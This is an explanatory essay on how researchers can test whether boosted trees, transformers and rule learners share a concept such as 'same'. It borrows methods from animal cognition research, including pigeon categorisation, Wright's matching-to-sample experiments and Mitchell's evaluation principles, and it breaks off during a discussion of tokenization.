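# How to test whether different kinds of learning system share a concept, using methods from the study of animal minds

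## Three kinds of learner and the problem of comparing them

Computer programs that learn from examples can work on quite different principles and still reach the same score on the same task. Suppose a researcher trains three such programs to judge whether two printed symbols are the same or different. One is a set of boosted decision trees, one is a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's chatbots), and one is a rule learner, which searches for a logical rule that fits the examples. On a test, each gives the right answer 95 times in 100. A colleague concludes from the scores that all three have learned the concept "same".

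The colleague may be right, but the scores are not enough to show it. Accuracy measures only how often the program was right on the cases tested. Saying that the program has a concept is a claim about what produces its answers, and so about what it would do with untested cases. A claim that a learner has a given concept is called a concept attribution. "Learner" here means any system that changes with experience, whether an animal or a trained model. The definition is this broad because most of what people know about testing concept attributions comes from work on animals.

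*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, ordinary neural networks and a pretrained transformer called TabPFN on 1,815 datasets laid out as tables. Going by the best score from each family, boosted trees came first on 31.6% of the datasets, the neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. These figures count narrow and wide wins alike, so they do not show how often the scores nearly coincide. They do show that no kind of learner always does best, so we cannot single one out on that basis as the one with the real concepts.

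### How each learner works and what it stores

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests on the columns of a table. Each test, called a split, compares one column with a threshold: is the age below 30.5? A case works its way down through the splits to an endpoint, or leaf, which holds a number. One small tree is a crude predictor. Boosting adds many of them, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left behind. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, which describes one of the most widely used versions, write the output as a sum:

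ŷ = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

Here x is the case, K is the number of trees, and each f is the number on the leaf where x lands in that tree. To grow a tree, the algorithm starts with a single leaf, tries the available splits on every column, keeps the one that reduces the error most after a penalty for added complexity, and repeats. There are too many possible trees to search them all.

If the measure of error is half the squared difference between prediction and target, a leaf's value is the sum of the errors remaining in that leaf, divided by the number of cases plus a constant that discourages large values. If the earlier trees put four cases 0.5 too low and the constant is 1, the new leaf gets 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, which closes most of the gap and leaves the rest to later trees. After training, the model consists of split thresholds, the order in which to apply them, and leaf values.

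A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or single symbols. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, introduced the design and used vectors with 512 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention compares the positions in the sequence and mixes into each vector some information from the positions that match it best. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. When the input is a pair of symbols, information about one can reach the other through attention.

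Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern all these operations, a little at a time to reduce the error on the examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the network computes new activations, the vectors inside its layers, for every input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of attempts to work out what networks do internally, treats the weights as implementing an algorithm that turns an input into an output through a series of activations. Nobody writes that algorithm down, so researchers have to work it out.

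Rule learners store something a person can read. The kind that matters here uses inductive logic programming, a method that represents both data and results as logical statements. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, introduce it with four people. Alice builds lego for a living and enjoys it. Bob has the same job but does not enjoy lego. Claire, an estate agent, enjoys lego; Dave, also an estate agent, does not. Only Alice is happy. The program receives these facts as background knowledge, with Alice as a positive example of happiness and the others as negative ones, and searches for rules that imply the positive example and none of the negative ones. It can find this clause:

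happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A)

In words, A is happy if A is a lego builder and enjoys lego. A is a variable, so the clause applies to anybody, including people who were not in the data.

The search is the hard part. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, count the possibilities for a toy problem with eight relations, such as "odd", "even" and "head of the list". If a rule may contain up to four conditions and four variables, there are at least 3,183,545 possible rules, and any set of them is a candidate answer. They remove pointless rules before the search starts, such as any that require a number to be both odd and even. Ten seconds of this filtering could cut a search from more than ten hours to two seconds. The person who sets up the problem still chooses the relations, and that choice determines which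 rules the search can reach.

### Why nobody can match the parts

The three models have no common component that could be compared directly. A threshold on a column in a decision tree does not correspond to any particular weight in a transformer, and the rule learner's clause with variables has no obvious counterpart in either. Reading that clause shows what the rule learner has stored, but gives no way of recognising the same thing in a hundred trees or a few million weights.

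The inputs differ too. An encoding is the form in which a case reaches a learner, such as pixels, tokens or table columns. The trees might get the pair K and R as two columns containing 11 and 18, the letters' places in the alphabet. The transformer might get two tokens, and the rule learner a logical fact that names two constants. Unlike bare tokens and constants, the numbers have an order and a distance between them, so the trees get information that the other two lack, and the three learners face slightly different tasks. Researchers therefore have to compare the learners at a coarser level than their parts, either by what they do across carefully chosen cases or by the steps of their computation, whatever carries out those steps.

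### The same/different task

The task in the opening example has a long history, and it is about as simple as a test of an abstract concept can be. The learner gets two items and gives one of two answers:

- K K: same
- K R: different

In the usual laboratory task, described in *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, an animal sees two or more figures at once and presses one key if they are identical and another if they are not. *Same/Different Abstract Concept Learning by Archerfish (Toxotes chatareus)* reports tests on archerfish and says that researchers have also tested pigeons, bees, dolphins, sea lions, parrots, crows, coatis and harbour seals. The archerfish paper also explains why the task is attractive. Members of an ordinary category such as "tree" share features that belong to the items themselves, but a pair of Ks and a pair of Rs share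 no such features. Both pairs are "same" because of a relation within each pair, which also holds for symbols that the learner has never met.

Ten symbols yield only 100 ordered pairs, so a learner with enough storage can succeed by memorizing the right answer for each, without using the relation between the symbols. This is an item-specific strategy, whereas a relational strategy depends only on how the items relate to each other. The two can earn identical scores on those 100 pairs, but a memorized list has no answer for a pair containing a new symbol. The full task therefore includes items never seen in training.

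Machine-learning researchers have adopted the task and its relatives. *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (2026) gives small transformers a version in which the right label depends on the pattern of matches among symbols, not on which symbols they are. A harder, two-level version asks whether the relation in one pair is the same as the relation in another. K K matches R R, because the symbols within each pair are the same, but it does not match K R. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical paper that uses this version as a case study, cites the psychologist Karl Lashley's 1948 view that the use of symbols rests on recognising similarity and not the other way round. If Lashley was right, the task tests something fairly basic, which makes the result interesting, but a learner that passes may not be able to do anything else with the concept.

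### What the study of animal minds offers

Comparative cognition is the study of how different animals take in, process, store and act on information. Its subjects have different bodies, senses and evolutionary histories, and none can explain its answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* says the field aims to find out how animals do what they do, not just whether they can do something clever. It quotes the primate researchers Michael Tomasello and Josep Call on the central obstacle: "the exact same behavior may be underlain by very different cognitive mechanisms".

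*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* notes that a pigeon and a monkey can produce similar-looking graphs by different processes, but argues that there is almost no evidence that they do, once researchers allow for differences in how they ran the tests. Neither equal scores nor differences in how the learners are built can settle whether they use the same process.

Learners that are built differently may still share a concept, much as different kinds of wing share features. A bird's wing is a modified forelimb, a bat's consists largely of elongated fingers, and an insect's is an outgrowth of its outer skeleton. All three produce lift, and they share features such as rigidity because lift requires them. Biologists call it convergent evolution when separate lineages arrive at similar solutions under similar pressures. Comparative psychologists make the same kind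 of argument about minds. Western scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and when, and cuttlefish appear to remember similar details about their meals, although the two lineages separated more than 550 million years ago.

The encyclopedia's account reveals a weak point in the analogy. The philosopher Paul Griffiths objects that claims of convergence in mental traits are hard to support, because researchers seldom know what problem a past animal faced or what constraints shaped the solution. This is easier with trained models, since the experimenter sets the problem and keeps the training data. But it is much harder to say what a concept must do to count as the same concept than to see whether a wing produces lift.

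Researchers who compare minds can make two kinds of error. Over-attribution means crediting a learner with a capacity it lacks. People are prone to this. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, almost everyone who watched a film of simple moving shapes described them in human terms, as chasing or fighting. Under-attribution means denying a capacity that the learner has, often because the test suited only humans. A stricter standard of proof reduces over-attribution but increases under-attribution, and a looser one does the reverse. Reducing both requires better experiments.

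### Bringing the methods to machines

In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (2025), Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz proposed that AI researchers adopt these methods. They start from what they call the cognition thesis, that systems built in very different ways can all give rise to cognition if their parts are suitably arranged. Whether a given machine has cognition is then a question to test by experiment.

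Their example of under-attribution in animals concerns dogs. In one test of whether an animal keeps track of hidden objects, the experimenter hides a reward in a container, moves the container out of sight, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly, and early researchers concluded that they lacked the ability. Later work found that the container distracted them, and other tests suggest that dogs can track hidden objects. The parallel for machines is arithmetic, where tests also understated what language models could do. Models often failed at sums such as 100,100,100 + 999,999, in part because their encoding split long numbers into awkward chunks. Grouping the digits from right to left greatly improved the results.

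Voudouris and colleagues illustrate over-attribution by pairing Clever Hans, the horse whose apparent arithmetic depended on unwitting cues from people, with neural networks that classify photographs. Such networks can match or beat human accuracy but fail badly on images altered in ways no person would notice, which suggests that they rely on surface features such as texture. The practical advice, which is not specific to neural networks, is to vary test conditions systematically, find out where failures come from, and control for every other explanation of a success.

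The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a more detailed proposal in a keynote lecture at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, sets out six principles:

1. Be aware of one's own habit of seeing human traits everywhere. What looks like a smile on a monkey's face signals terror.
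2. Doubt every hypothesis, one's own included, and design controls for other strategies that could produce the behaviour. A 2007 study found that infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill. A second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scenes, and when they moved the bounce, the infants' choices followed it. The dispute ran on until 2024, when a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.
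3. Vary the test items. GPT-3 and some later models did well on letter puzzles but got substantially worse when the puzzles used a reordered alphabet, while people coped about as well as before.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
5. Separate competence from performance. An infant who does not search for a hidden toy may know that the toy still exists and be unable to coordinate the search.
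6. Analyse failures, and publish negative results.

The evidence for the fourth principle bears most directly on the three models with equal scores. Mitchell's group gave people and several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms one coloured grid into another, and asked them to produce the answer and state the rule. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In the remaining cases, the model's rule was wrong or fitted the examples but missed the intended idea. The models received each colour as a digit, and one stated rule relied on numerical properties of those digits, which are irrelevant to the puzzle and can't be seen by someone looking at the colours.

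The rule a model states is weak evidence of how it produced its grid. Mitchell reports that the models' rules almost always matched their grids, but they would also match if a model composed its explanation afterwards to fit the grid. The study still shows that a count of correct grids can combine answers with different explanations.

Other papers draw on animal research for different purposes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that research on whether AI systems scheme against their users repeats mistakes from the ape-language studies of the 1960s and 1970s. *Just aware enough* (2026) recommends judging a system by its abilities across suitable tasks rather than by success on one. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that an artificial agent's psychological profile may shift with its instructions, tools and safety training, none of which has a close equivalent in a pigeon. Researchers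 have also tested learners directly in the Animal-AI Testbed, which adapts laboratory tasks for animals to a virtual world. Children aged 6 to 10 and AI agents performed similarly on basic navigation, but the children did better on hidden objects and detours.

Nearly all of this work compares neural networks with people or animals. Neither of the main proposals includes boosted trees or rule learners among its examples, so extending the methods to them needs justification. Some of the hazards also change. People are unlikely to read humanlike understanding into a table of thresholds, but a rule learner's clause may contain a relation that its programmer named "same", and the name doesn't prove anything about what the relation picks out. The larger change is the loss of the human reference point. Mitchell could check a model's rule against the one that the puzzle's author had in mind and that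 most people found. There is no such reference for comparing a set of trees with a transformer, so the experimenter has to specify beforehand what would count as having the same concept.

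## Deciding what "the same concept" means

Two researchers can agree about every result on the same/different task and still disagree about whether the three models share the concept "same". One may think matching answers are enough, while the other may object that the models work in different ways. They can't settle this by appealing to a standard meaning of "concept", because the term has "no generally accepted definition" (Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues, 2008, *Concept Learning in Animals*).

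Researchers who choose their claim after the test can pick whichever meaning of "the same concept" fits the results. The four claims below, ordered from weakest to strongest, cover most of what people mean by a shared concept.

| Claim | What it says about two learners | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested agreement | They give the same answers on the cases tested. | Different answers on a tested case |
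| Agreement over a range | They give the same answers on every case in a range stated beforehand, such as all pairs of capital letters. | Different answers on any case in the range, including cases left out of the original test |
| Shared use | They use the same information in the same way across several tasks. | A change in the information that alters one learner's behaviour but not the other's, or a task in which only one of them can use it |
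| Shared algorithm | They go through the same internal steps. | A step that one learner's answers depend on and that has no counterpart in the other |

Each claim implies the ones above it, as long as the range and tasks stay the same. The wording is strict, so a researcher who wants to allow occasional slips should say beforehand how many.

To establish even tested agreement, the weakest claim, a researcher has to compare the models answer by answer, because models with equal scores can still disagree. Two models that are each right on 95 pairs out of 100 may have made their five mistakes on different pairs, and would then disagree on ten.

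### Agreeing on the data and differing elsewhere

Machine-learning theory defines a concept in a way that suits the two weaker claims. A concept is a function that gives 1 to every possible case that falls under it and 0 to every other case. The cases that get a 1 are the concept's extension, and listing them gives the same information as the function. On this definition, two learners have the same concept if they would answer alike on every possible case, however they arrive at their answers.

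A small example shows how far this is from agreeing on the data. Let the cases be the 676 ordered pairs of capital letters, and let the training data be the 16 pairs that use only A, C, E and G. Consider three models:

- The identity model answers "same" if the two letters match.
- The neighbour model receives each letter as its position in the alphabet and answers "same" if the positions differ by less than 1.5.
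- The list model answers "same" for A A, C C, E E and G G, and "different" for everything else.

All three models get the 16 training pairs right. The positions in those pairs differ by 0, 2, 4 or 6, so a threshold of 1.5 fits them as well as a threshold of 0.5, which would be correct for any pair. The models give different answers on other letters.

| Pair | Identity model | Neighbour model | List model |
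|---|---|---|---|
| A C (in the data) | different | different | different |
| A B | different | same | different |
| K K | same | same | different |

The list model is wrong about every matching pair of new letters. But over the full range it disagrees with the identity model on only 22 pairs, while the neighbour model disagrees on 50, so by that count the list model looks closer to having the right concept. Matching pairs are so rare that a model that always answered "different" would agree with the identity model on 650 of the 676 pairs, or 96%. Anyone who claims agreement over a range should therefore report matching and non-matching pairs separately.

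Practitioners call this problem underspecification. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes it as what happens when a training procedure can produce many distinct predictors that are alike on familiar kinds of validation data but differ in deployment. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) try to reduce disagreement on individual cases among models with similar accuracy. More consistent predictions would help to establish agreement but would not answer the question of shared use.

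No finite test can establish agreement over a large range without some assumption about what the learners might have learned. In the letter example, 660 pairs lie outside the training data, so 2⁶⁶⁰ different functions fit that data perfectly, and testing one more pair eliminates only half of them. But if the identity, neighbour and list models are the only candidates, testing A B and K K is enough to pick out the identity model. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalizes this kind of search as finding the least resource-intensive intervention on which two candidate models disagree.

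School examinations rely on a similar assumption, that people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*). Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a few questions expose the mistake. The paper defines a keystone as a minimal set of questions that nobody who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly. A keystone for people works for a language model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as people's. They may not be, since *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, describes current models as succeeding and failing in patterns unlike those of any natural system. A comparison of trees with a transformer therefore needs its own list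 of candidate functions, based on what each system could learn from its encoding.

### Pigeons and photographs

The best-known attempt to show that animals have concepts tested agreement over a very wide range of pictures. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck a key when a photograph contained people. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, extended the method to trees, bodies of water and one particular woman, photographed from time to time over about a year. Each of the eleven pigeons worked on one category and saw 80 slides per session, about half of which contained the target. Pecking sometimes earned food when the target was present, but never otherwise. The tree experiment used 1,840 pictures, with trees near, far away or partly hidden.

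After about 75 sessions, the experimenters ran ten sessions with new pictures only. For each bird they estimated the probability that a picture with the target drew faster pecking than a picture without it, where 0.5 was chance and 1 was perfect. The averages were 0.85 for trees and 0.79 each for water and the woman, about the same as in training. At least three of the four birds in the tree experiment correctly rejected a picture of celery and one of a vine climbing a wall. The experimenters could not find a feature common to all the tree pictures. A tree did not have to be green, leafy or upright for the pigeons to accept it, and some green, leafy things were not trees.

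Herrnstein and colleagues accepted that these scores did not prove that the pigeons' categories matched human ones. The birds might have used a flicker of light or a sound from the apparatus to choose correctly. The researchers therefore chose one set of new pictures that people would find easy and another that people would find hard. With the hard set, nine of the eleven birds fell to roughly chance. This is good evidence that nearly all the birds relied on the pictures and that their categories overlapped with human ones, but it does not show that the categories were the same.

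Memory explains part of the success in experiments like this. In later work that Zentall and colleagues review, pigeons sorted photographs of cats, flowers, cars and chairs by pecking one of four keys, so chance was 25%. They scored 81% on familiar pictures and 64% on new ones, which suggests that they had memorized some of the familiar ones. But memorizing was not necessary, since another group reached 70% on four similar categories without ever seeing a picture twice.

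### Recognizing something as a tree

In *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals* (1991), the philosopher Colin Allen and the zoologist Marc Hauser grant that the pigeons could sort the pictures but deny that this shows a pigeon has the concept of a tree. They distinguish recognizing an X from recognizing something as an X. To recognize an X, a learner only has to separate Xs from other things, by any means. To recognize something as an X, it needs an internal representation of X that is separate from the features it uses to pick out Xs.

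Allen and Hauser use the example of the distributor, a part that sends current to the spark plugs in older car engines. A person can learn to pick distributors out of a pile of engine parts by their shape, without knowing what they do. Somebody who knows what a distributor does can also accept one with an unfamiliar shape and reject a lookalike that does a different job. Allen and Hauser deny that the first person has the concept because he needs no information about distributors except their shape. Being fooled by a lookalike would not by itself show that he lacks the concept, since lookalikes also fool people who have it. Nor could the argument about the pigeons rest on such mistakes, because nobody showed them realistic model trees.

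The biologist E. O. Wilson described an example from nature in the ant *Pogonomyrmex barbatus*. When a nestmate's corpse has decomposed for a day or more, the first worker to find it touches it with her antennae, picks it up and carries it to the refuse pile. Workers do the same with bits of paper treated with an extract of dead ants, and with almost anything daubed with oleic acid, a product of decomposition. They even carry out live nestmates daubed with the acid.

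In an ordinary nest, the things that smell of oleic acid are the dead ants, so the ants' rule picks out the right ants. Allen and Hauser conclude that the ants recognize dead nestmates but do not recognize them as dead. People rely on many signs of death and can revise them. For example, after cardiopulmonary resuscitation was invented, a missing pulse was still evidence of death but was no longer conclusive.

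The ant example also shows why a researcher has to state the range of cases that a claim about a shared concept covers. A person and an ant could agree about every body in an undisturbed nest, but if the range also includes daubed nestmates, a single live ant on the refuse pile refutes the claim.

### Two marks of a concept

Allen and Hauser propose two signs that an experimenter can look for to judge whether a learner has a concept of X. The learner should be able to take in information about X from varied inputs and use it to guide behaviour in varied situations. It should also be able to change what it takes as evidence of X.

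Herrnstein's pigeons had no opportunity to do either, because they saw only photographs, could respond only by pecking, and worked under a reward rule that never changed. Allen and Hauser therefore leave open whether pigeons have concepts and object only to inferring from the experiment that they do. They are less accurate when they add that Herrnstein and colleagues never said that pigeons have concepts. Herrnstein and colleagues wrote in the results of their 1976 paper that all three experiments "demonstrated a concept involving a class of natural objects".

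Allen and Hauser sketch two thought experiments about death. In the first, a vervet monkey's infant has died, and a hidden speaker plays a recording of its distress call. If the mother looks towards the speaker as she did when the infant was alive, that gives no evidence that she has a concept of death. If she becomes agitated and searches, she may be surprised to hear a dead infant, or she may think it is nearby. Allen and Hauser think the strongest evidence would be if she ignored the call. Infants are rarely away from the group for more than an hour or two, so a mother who believed hers was only missing ought to search. They concede that a lack of response is hard to interpret, since she may not have heard the recording or may have taken it for another infant's call.

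The second experiment tests whether animals can revise what they count as evidence of death. The experimenter gives one animal a drug that makes it look dead, lets its companions react, and lets it revive in front of them. Later the experimenter drugs the same animal again, and then a different one. If the companions no longer treat either animal as dead, but still react normally to an animal they have seen killed, they have changed what they count as evidence. If they change their behaviour only towards the original animal, the result is ambiguous. They may lack a general concept of death, or they may have it and think this animal is faking.

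These signs can be used to test whether two learners share the use of a concept. A model might answer every letter pair correctly and still be unable to use the same relation to find duplicates in a list. Mancoridis and colleagues found gaps of this sort when they tested seven language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example. They also got a little over a quarter of yes-or-no classifications wrong, where guessing would get half wrong. These rates may not hold for newer models. The result still counts against inferring shared use from a good definition, because a person who can define a rhyme scheme can normally also recognize one.

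### The same algorithm

Two learners could pass all these tests and get their answers in different ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) demonstrates this with transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One way is to sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, 3 and so on. Another is to look for duplicates, since ten numbers between 1 and 10 with no duplicates must include them all. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, coded each into a transformer and made 100 variants of each transformer. All 600 models scored at least 96%.

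They then compared the models' internal activations, using a measure that is high when each model resembles the other's variants as closely as its own. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with the counting algorithms. Whether two sorting algorithms are "the same" therefore depends on how much detail one includes. Both sort and then check, but one may sort upwards and the other downwards. For this reason, Sun and Toneva make their definition relative to a chosen level of abstraction, and they show that a definition without one has absurd consequences.

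Anyone who claims that systems share an algorithm for "same" also has to choose a level of description. "Compare the two symbols, then report the result" might describe all three models from the opening example, but a description that mentions thresholds might fit only the trees. Researchers can test such descriptions with causal abstraction, which maps a system's internal states to the steps of a simpler algorithm and checks the mapping by changing those states.

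### Whether a concept needs language

Some philosophers would reject any search for shared concepts in animals. Donald Davidson argued that a creature without language has no concepts. A dog that barks up a tree seems to believe that a cat is up there. Davidson said that to believe this, the dog must have the concept of a cat. This requires many related beliefs, such as that cats are animals and can climb, as well as being able to tell cats from other things. It also requires some grasp of beliefs as things that can be false. A man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket and finds none is surprised because he sees that he was wrong about how things are. Davidson held that only a user of language can have this idea of objective truth.

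He also doubted that even a fluent program could mean anything by its words if it only exchanged messages, because it would have too little contact with the things they refer to.

One reply is that Davidson's standard is too high, since it seems to deny beliefs to people with severe language impairments. Allen gave a more constructive reply in 1999, proposing that we may reasonably credit an organism with a concept of X if it can tell some Xs from non-Xs, can detect some of its own mistakes, and gets better at the task as a result. Detecting a mistake requires some standard apart from how things look at the moment, which is part of what Davidson wanted, but it does not obviously require language. Vervet monkeys may meet these conditions. They have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and young monkeys sometimes give the wrong call and improve with age.

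Improvement alone does not meet Allen's test. Boosted trees also improve by correcting errors, but the training program, not the trees, detects those errors by comparing the predictions with the labels. Applying the test to the monkeys would require showing that they notice their own mistakes and do not simply learn from how others respond.

Allen called his proposal empirical, but observation can show only whether an animal meets his conditions. Counting such an animal as having a concept is a decision about how to use the word. Allen compared his conditions to blood on a suspect's socks, which is good evidence of murder but isn't part of what "murder" means. That comparison assumes we already know what we are looking for. We know what murder is and can check the blood against other facts, but what would count as an animal's concept is still in dispute.

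The objection is sound, but it applies equally to Davidson. The monkeys' calls do not refute his account, because he could accept every observation and describe it differently. But the observations can make one description more useful than another. The philosopher Nicholas Shea takes a similar approach in the *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*. He starts by pointing to the representations people use when they deliberate, and treats their properties as open to discovery. For example, people seem able to recombine concepts freely, but if that turned out to be wrong, he would revise the theory of concepts rather than conclude that people have none.

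### What a comparison is for

Boyle (2023), in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, offers an explanation of why these disputes keep repeating the same arguments. Optimists report that an animal or machine has some human capacity. Sceptics point to a difference from the human version, and optimists reply that the sceptics have defined the capacity too narrowly. People argued in the same way about whether AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was creative.

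Boyle proposes treating such questions as questions about natural kinds, the categories a science needs to explain and predict well. Different sciences need different categories. Alaska's ABC islands have brown bears that are descended from both polar bears and brown bears and can breed with either. Geneticists have reason to count them as polar bears, but ecologists do not, because the animals live as brown bears do. Neither group is mistaken, and there is no further fact about whether the bears are "really" polar bears. Boyle argues that it likewise makes no sense to ask whether an animal has a capacity without saying which science the question is for. Asking about mechanisms instead does not avoid the difficulty, because two mechanisms may process information in the same way but differ biologically.

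For trained models, the purpose of the comparison can determine which of the four claims matters. An engineer who wants to replace a transformer with a set of trees that needs less compute needs the two to agree over the range of inputs expected in use. If the replacement will also have to handle new tasks, the engineer needs evidence of shared use. A researcher who wants to explain a large network by studying a small one needs them to share an algorithm. Boyle's account fits this well, but it leaves open which categories are useful for comparing trees with transformers. Comparative psychologists have had a century to learn which categories help them predict, and researchers comparing trees with transformers have much less to go on.

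The choice of definition also affects whether sharing a concept is a matter of degree. Boyle expects fairly definite answers once the science is clear, except in borderline cases, but no single yes or no for all purposes. Agreement across a range of cases is strictly yes or no, since one disagreement refutes it. The share of cases on which two models agree is a matter of degree, though, and depends on which cases one counts. Similarity of algorithm also comes in degrees, as the sorting models show.

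Allen and Hauser mention another way that two systems could partly share a concept. Many philosophers and computer scientists think of concepts as parts of a network, each understood through its links to others. On this view, an animal's concept of death matches a human one to the extent that it has similar links. A rule learner whose only clause defines when two letters match has almost no links to other concepts. On this view, it could give the same answers as a transformer on every pair of letters and still share very little of the concept.

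## Giving each learner a fair test

After choosing a concept that two learners might share, a researcher needs to give each learner a test that would reveal the concept if the learner had it. A learner may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because something unrelated interfered. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes these cases using two terms from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain an ability. Performance is what the system does in a situation that requires that knowledge. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim", whereas one who can't follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

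Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when experimenters showed them some objects resting on a surface and others floating in midair, the infants looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Firestone concludes that the infants knew about gravity but had poor control of their hands.

The dogs that lost track of a reward when a container carried it out of sight had a similar problem. Psychologists call this task invisible displacement because the animal has to work out a movement it cannot see. A 2014 study by Corsin Müller and colleagues, which Voudouris and colleagues cite, found that such a container also lowered dogs' scores in visible displacement tasks, where the dogs can see the reward move. That supports the explanation that the container distracted them.

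Pigeons tend to be wary of anything new, so their accuracy often drops when unfamiliar pictures appear. According to *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, this is an inherent problem for tests that use new items to find out whether a bird has learned a rule.

### Wright's matching experiment

The container hid an ability that dogs apparently already had. A procedure can also change what a learner acquires, as Anthony Wright of the University of Texas found with pigeons in *Concept Learning and Learning Strategies* (1997). The birds learned matching to sample, which is closely related to the same/different task. A sample picture appears in the middle with a comparison picture on either side, and the bird gets food for pecking the one that matches the sample.

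Pigeons had often mastered this task and then failed with new pictures. The accepted explanation was that they learned a separate if-then rule for each sample, such as "if the sample is a duck, choose the duck". Wright designed the experiment to test that explanation, using three cartoons: a duck, an apple and a bunch of grapes. There were 12 displays, because each of the three samples had two wrong choices and there were two ways of arranging the right and wrong choices.

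Wright split the displays into two sets of six. In each set, every cartoon was the sample twice, the correct choice once on each side, and the wrong choice once on each side. Half the birds in each group trained on one set and half on the other. A bird that trained with duck, duck, apple (from left to right, with the sample in the middle) would see duck, duck, grapes only in the test. An if-then rule about ducks works for both displays, but remembering the first display as a whole does not help with the second. A further test used cartoons that the birds had never seen. Together, the two tests distinguish three strategies.

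| What the bird learned | Six untrained displays | New cartoons |
|---|---|---|
| The look of each whole display and which side to peck | Chance (50%) | Chance |
| An if-then rule for each sample | As good as in training | Chance |
| The matching relation | As good as in training | As good as in training |

Wright's *Learning Strategies in Matching to Sample* describes an experiment with four groups of four pigeons. Depending on the group, the birds had to peck the sample 0, 1, 10 or 20 times before the comparison pictures appeared. In the zero-peck group, all three pictures appeared at once. Each bird did 84 trials a day until it scored at least 70% on all six displays in two sessions in a row. Over the next ten sessions, it saw each untrained display once per session, mixed in with the usual trials. Five more sessions added 50 trials with new cartoons, each used in only one trial so that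 the birds could not learn the answers during the test.

The birds that pecked the sample once or not at all showed little or no transfer to either the untrained displays or the new cartoons, apparently because they had memorized whole displays. The birds that pecked 10 times averaged 66% on new cartoons, against 78% on the training displays. Their individual scores on new cartoons ranged only from 60% to 70%, so the average did not come from mixing birds that had the concept with birds that lacked it. Only the birds that pecked 20 times fully learned the matching concept, scoring about 80% on both the new cartoons and the training displays. The birds had learned different things even though all 16 had met the same training standard.

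Wright found almost no evidence of if-then rules, and was shocked when the first pilot birds failed on new arrangements of familiar cartoons. The evidence that birds memorized the displays comes mainly from ruling out the alternatives, but an unpublished test also supports it. When the experimenters turned the duck upside down, birds that had apparently memorized the displays fell to chance accuracy, while the 20-peck birds had no trouble.

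Wright suggests that repeated pecking directed attention to the sample and broke the display into separate pictures. Nobody measured attention, though, and more pecking did not always go with higher scores. Two other birds that had to peck 40 times scored 70% and 66% on new cartoons. They had only five or seven sessions at that requirement, so Wright may have tested them too early.

A follow-up, *Learning strategies in matching to sample* (2008), found no systematic difference between 1 and 20 pecks. Its pigeons could handle untrained displays but not new pictures, as would be expected if they had learned if-then rules, and they also seemed to have partly memorized the displays. The position of the screen may be one reason for the discrepancy. Wright's birds pecked down at pictures on the floor, as they would at seeds, whereas the screen is traditionally upright.

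Requiring twenty pecks therefore does not always teach pigeons to match. The two experiments still support the idea that the training procedure can determine which strategy an animal learns, but it is unclear which parts of the procedure matter most.

### What tokenization changes

Procedure has similar effects on language models. Tokenization, the step that cuts text into tokens, produced the awkward chunks that hampered earlier models' arithmetic. Model families still cut numbers differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models receive each digit as a separate token, so 347 becomes three tokens, while newer Llama models receive 347 as one token.

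The form of a model's answer matters, as well as how the model reads the question. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers from scratch to add three-digit numbers. Some read each number digit by digit and others read it as one token. Independently of that, some wrote the answer digit by digit and others as one token. During training, a model that writes one digit at a time gets a separate correction for each digit, whereas a model that writes 578 as a single token must choose all three digits at once and gets no indication of which digit was wrong.

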